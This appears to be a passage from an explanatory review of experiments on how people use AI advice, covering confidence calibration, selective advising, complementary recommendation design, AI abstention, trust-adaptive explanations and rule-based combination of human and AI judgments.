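In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI's help to test how much the calibration of its confidence scores matters. Each participant saw both well-calibrated and miscalibrated scores. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with well-calibrated scores and by 2 points with miscalibrated ones, a gain that could be due to chance. People were more likely to accept an answer when the AI stated high confidence in it, which led them to accept wrong answers. They also tended to reject correct answers when miscalibrated scores were low.

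The gap between 20 and 2 points shows how much harm misleading scores can do. To learn what good scores add, researchers would need to compare advice that has them with advice that has no score. Participants also rated the AI as more useful when its confidence was high. Like trust scales, those ratings do not show whether people overestimated the AI.

Many people keep their own answer even when an AI shows perfectly calibrated confidence scores. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors each diagnose 30 patients from written symptoms. For each patient, the doctors chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis with a calibrated confidence score, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. When a correct AI disagreed with them, doctors with low trust kept their own wrong diagnosis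 68 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the other doctors.

### Advising only when advice is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, changed when people saw the advice but not the advice itself. Their 1,096 participants estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, in steps of 10 percent. After a participant made a first estimate, software used that estimate, an algorithm's estimate and the defendant's details to determine whether to show the algorithm's estimate. Participants could revise their own estimate only if they were shown the algorithm's.

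To build this advising policy, Noti and Chen used 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. They labeled each estimate by whether the algorithm or the person had come closer to what the defendant actually did, and trained a model to predict that label. The algorithm had been closer in only a third of cases.

The table gives the average score in each group, which is 1 minus the squared error. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

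| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Adopted it exactly, when it differed from theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| When the policy predicted it would help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it was in fact closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 72% |

The policy made the right choice about whether to advise 74 percent of the time. People who always saw the estimate did better than people who never saw it. The policy's users did better still, but this further gain was only about a fifth as large. The last row is an upper limit that no real system can reach, because it requires knowing what each defendant will do.

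People adopted advice far more readily when they saw it less often. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. It also appeared within the group that got advice at random, where participants who happened to see less advice adopted more of what they saw. People may stop paying attention to something that appears every time. But people who always saw the algorithm's estimates also learned to make similar ones, so their remaining disagreements may have been those they felt strongly about.

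People accepted advice at a higher rate with the learned policy, but they did not follow more advice in total. They saw the algorithm's estimate in 37 cases out of 100 and adopted it in at most 74 percent of those, or 27 cases. People who always saw the estimate adopted it in up to 31 cases out of 100. The policy's advantage came from choosing the cases in which to show the estimate.

The policy also changed which mistakes people made. If an estimate above 30 percent counts as high risk, people using the policy wrongly labelled 23 percent of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38 percent among people who always saw the advice. But they missed 51 percent of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42 percent. A court more worried about missed cases might prefer to show the advice every time.

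Noti and Chen's results cover people's estimates and their responses to advice, but not how reliable people thought the algorithm was. Selective advice could still help someone like Ana, who ignores the program because she has a high opinion of her own reading. If she knows that the program shows its label only when she is probably wrong, each label she sees is evidence against that opinion as well as evidence about the case. If she dismisses the label anyway, she keeps her first answer and the policy has no effect.

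### Designing recommendations around the people who receive them

A designer who knows how people respond to advice can also change what the AI recommends. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, model an algorithm that can recommend an action, recommend against it or stay silent. They assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone in the opposite direction. Two facts then settle what a person does in any case: the decision they would make if the algorithm were silent, and whether they would comply with a recommendation. It follows that:

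value of the final decisions = value of people's own decisions + net gain from the decisions that recommendations change

A recommendation adds nothing if the person ignores it or would have done the same without it. The designer should therefore aim for good advice when it will change a decision, even if that makes the algorithm a worse predictor overall.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this with 1,083 people who each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew each applicant's role, and the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineers were good, as were 60 percent of the sales applicants and 40 percent of the communications applicants. Participants could look up how many applicants of each type and role were good, and they saw their algorithm's rule. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the type alone would decide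 correctly 76 percent of the time.

| Algorithm | Recommends hiring | Recommends against | Silent on | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 69.5% | |
| Predictive | B, C, D, E | A | | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Triage | D, E | A | B, C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage | D | A, E | B, C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

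The predictive algorithm makes the best decisions an algorithm could make without a person. It recommends hiring type E because at least half of those applicants are good. The complementary algorithm leaves engineers out of the calculation, since people already know to hire them. Fewer than half of the remaining type E applicants are good, so it recommends against hiring type E. This is bad advice for type E engineers, but participants could see which applicants were engineers and often overruled it.

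People thus rejected the complementary algorithm's advice more often than the predictive algorithm's, but made better decisions with it. A team that chose between the two by how often people accepted the advice would have picked the predictive algorithm.

The complementary algorithm improved decisions even though it always made a recommendation, so withholding advice was not essential to the improvement. A perfectly rational person would have done best with complementary triage, making only one mistake in 25 decisions. In practice, people did no better with it than with the simpler complementary algorithm, and the small difference between the two could be due to chance. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that people make worse use of complicated rules.

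Their analysis covers decisions and compliance, so it includes beliefs about reliability only as far as they affect whether people comply. This is enough to show whom the approach could help. If Ana never complies, no redesign of the advice can help her. With his weight of 0.3 and his belief that the program is 90 percent accurate, Emil accepts its answer whenever he is less than about 66 percent sure of his own. A program designed around those scans could improve his decisions without changing what he thinks of it. But the designer would have to know which scans those were, whereas the researchers in the hiring experiment had set up the applicants themselves.

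### What silence does to the advice that follows

Noti and Chen found that people accept advice more readily when it is scarce, but a later experiment suggests that this effect depends on who receives the advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or paying off debts. Each question had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then saw the AI's recommendation, rated their confidence in the recommendation, and could change their choice. They never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

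One group received AI advice on every decision. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. The researchers told this group that the AI gave advice when it was likely to help, but they chose the decisions without advice at random. On the last two decisions, the AI gave both groups advice, recommending a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

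| | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 people who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of silence differed significantly between these groups. The drop among the other 340, taken alone, could be due to chance. How skilled people thought they were made a difference, but how often they chose a good option did not.

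The self-rated experts resemble Ana. On the first two decisions, their average confidence was about 75 in their own choices and 84 to 85 in the AI's recommendations, compared with 61 and 78 in the whole sample. But when the AI later disagreed with them, they usually kept their own answer. Their early ratings of the AI may be inflated, since most of those first recommendations confirmed a choice they had already made.

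Participants could not have overestimated the AI's advice, because it was always good. But the experiment shows that a design can get confident people to use an AI more without raising their opinion of it. Holding back advice had no significant effect on how confident people were in the AI's recommendations, whether or not they rated themselves as experts.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who feel competent find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgment, and that silence gives them a rest. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was poor, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent when the AI kept advising. With the silent AI it rose from 61 to 67 percent, so the silence seems to have prevented a decline. Self-rated experts also reported less mental effort with the silent AI, 2.1 instead of 2.6 on a 5-point scale. However, the researchers calculate that this difference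 in effort explains only about 2 points of the increase in acceptance.

Disagreement may explain part of the remaining difference. On the two decisions where the silent AI gave no advice, the other AI always recommended a good option other than the one the participant had chosen. By the end of the sixth decision, it had contradicted people about three times on average, compared with about once for the silent AI. The researchers found no sign that self-rated experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but only 55 of them were in that group. An AI that confirmed the participant's choice on those two decisions would make a better comparison.

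### Adapting the support to the person

If silence helps some people and may put others off, a system could give each person different support. Srinivasan and Thomason built one that adjusted its support after each case, based on the person's latest trust rating. If the rating was below 5, the next recommendation came with a short explanation of why the AI's answer might be right, and if it was above 8, the system gave reasons why the answer might be wrong.

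Experiments with doctors, and with members of the public answering school science questions, tested explanations that changed with the person's trust in the AI. When trust was low, explanations supporting the advice cut the rejection of correct advice by 13 to 31 percent. When trust was high, explanations of why the advice might be wrong cut the acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23 percent. Showing the same explanations regardless of trust worked less well, and always showing supporting ones made doctors' decisions less accurate. A 10-second pause before the final decision also reduced the acceptance of wrong advice when trust was high. A message that the AI was thinking, shown for 10 seconds when trust was low, had no clear benefit.

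The AI in these experiments was simulated, so Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science task with Llama 3.1, a small language model Meta released in 2024, and 30 people in each group. When trust was low, people rejected correct advice 44 percent of the time with adaptive support and 65 percent without it. When trust was high, they accepted wrong advice 42 percent of the time with the support and 56 percent without it. These figures pool answers from different people when their trust was low or high, and the support could have changed who reached those levels of trust.

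The method could backfire for someone who overestimates an AI and ignores it. Emil thinks highly of the program and might give it a 9. The system would then show him reasons to doubt its label, even though he already gives it too little weight. Ana might also give it a 9 for accuracy, but the question is how much she trusts the AI to help her, and she might answer 3 because she thinks she doesn't need help. She would then see supporting explanations, which are more likely to do her good. A single trust rating mixes people's opinion of the program's accuracy with their opinion of whether they need help, so it can't be used to tell whether Emil or Ana overestimates the program.

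The designers assumed that high trust leads people to follow advice, and on average it did. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. But they calculated this correlation from averages at each level of trust, which hide people who rate the AI highly and still reject its advice.

The system also needs a new trust rating after every case, which few professionals would have time to give. Srinivasan and Thomason tried instead to infer trust from how often the AI and the person had been right. Their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with people's ratings, and none of their methods reliably detected low or high trust.

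Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes a 2026 system by Zana Buçinca, Krzysztof Gajos and Maja Malaya that learns which support suits whom. It uses reinforcement learning, a method that tries different actions and repeats those that lead to good results. For each decision, the system considers the person's estimated skill, how much they enjoy thinking hard, and the AI's confidence. It then shows a full recommendation, shows a partial explanation or withholds the answer. Its designers can set it to aim for correct decisions now or for what the person learns over time.

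In two experiments, 316 and 964 people chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. In both, those who used the system designed for accuracy made significantly more correct decisions than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases they also did better than either people alone or the AI alone.

These results concern performance, and the factors Harvard SEAS lists do not include belief in the AI. If Ana and Ben were equally skilled and enjoyed thinking equally, a system that relied only on those factors would give them the same support, even though Ben follows the program and Ana ignores it. The system could learn what works on average for people like them, but it would also have to consider how Ana had responded to earlier advice to learn that she needs something else.

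### Combining answers by a rule

Every design so far leaves the person to decide how much weight to give the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* tests the hybrid confirmation tree, a method that removes this step. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

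The researchers tested the rule on 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting lesions during colonoscopies, detecting deepfakes and false headlines, classifying reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, they applied the rule to the AI's answer and every possible pair of people who had judged the case without advice. They then compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice in the usual way.

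The rule did better in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points. The researchers also compared it with 16 designs in which the AI explained its answers. The rule was more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. Those three all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people alone were right only 51 percent of the time, so the second person did little better than chance.

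The gain comes from disagreements in which the AI is right. People who received advice switched to the AI's correct answer only 34 percent of the time, while an independent second person agreed with it 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. The second person sided with the first in only 47 percent of those cases, because people and the AI tend to find the same cases hard.

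The table applies these rates to the earlier example of an AI that is right 80 percent of the time and a person who is right 70 percent of the time.

| AI | Person | Cases in 100 | Correct with ordinary advice | Correct with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 | 8 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 75 | 80 |

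In this example the rule adds about 5 correct answers but only matches the AI alone. The calculation is rough because the rates are averages over tasks on which people and AIs had different accuracies. The rule also uses more labour, since between 22 and 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, needed a second person, while people with ordinary advice worked alone. Some of the gain may come from the extra opinion, so a fairer test would let people with ordinary advice consult a colleague on the same share of cases.

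The researchers reanalyzed old judgments, so nobody worked under the rule. A radiologist called in only for disputes might read those scans differently. If the radiologist also knew which answer was the AI's, their judgment would no longer be independent.

*Beyond AI advice* compares accuracy and does not measure how reliable people thought the AI was. Under this rule, neither people's opinion of the AI nor their opinion of themselves affects the outcome, so even if Ana and Emil kept overestimating the program, it would count as much for them as for everyone else. In the five datasets that allowed a comparison by skill, the least accurate third of people gained the most, 8 points more than from ordinary advice, while the most accurate third gained about 2. If Ana is less accurate than she thinks, she may have the most to gain.

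In return, Ana gives up the right to overrule the program. At present she can look at its label, decide it is wrong and keep her reading. Under the rule she never sees the label, and the program and a colleague can outvote her. She also cannot reconsider a case when she and the program agree, even if she had doubts. Every final answer needs the support of at least one person, but the hospital would have to settle who is responsible when Ana reads a scan correctly and the other two are wrong.
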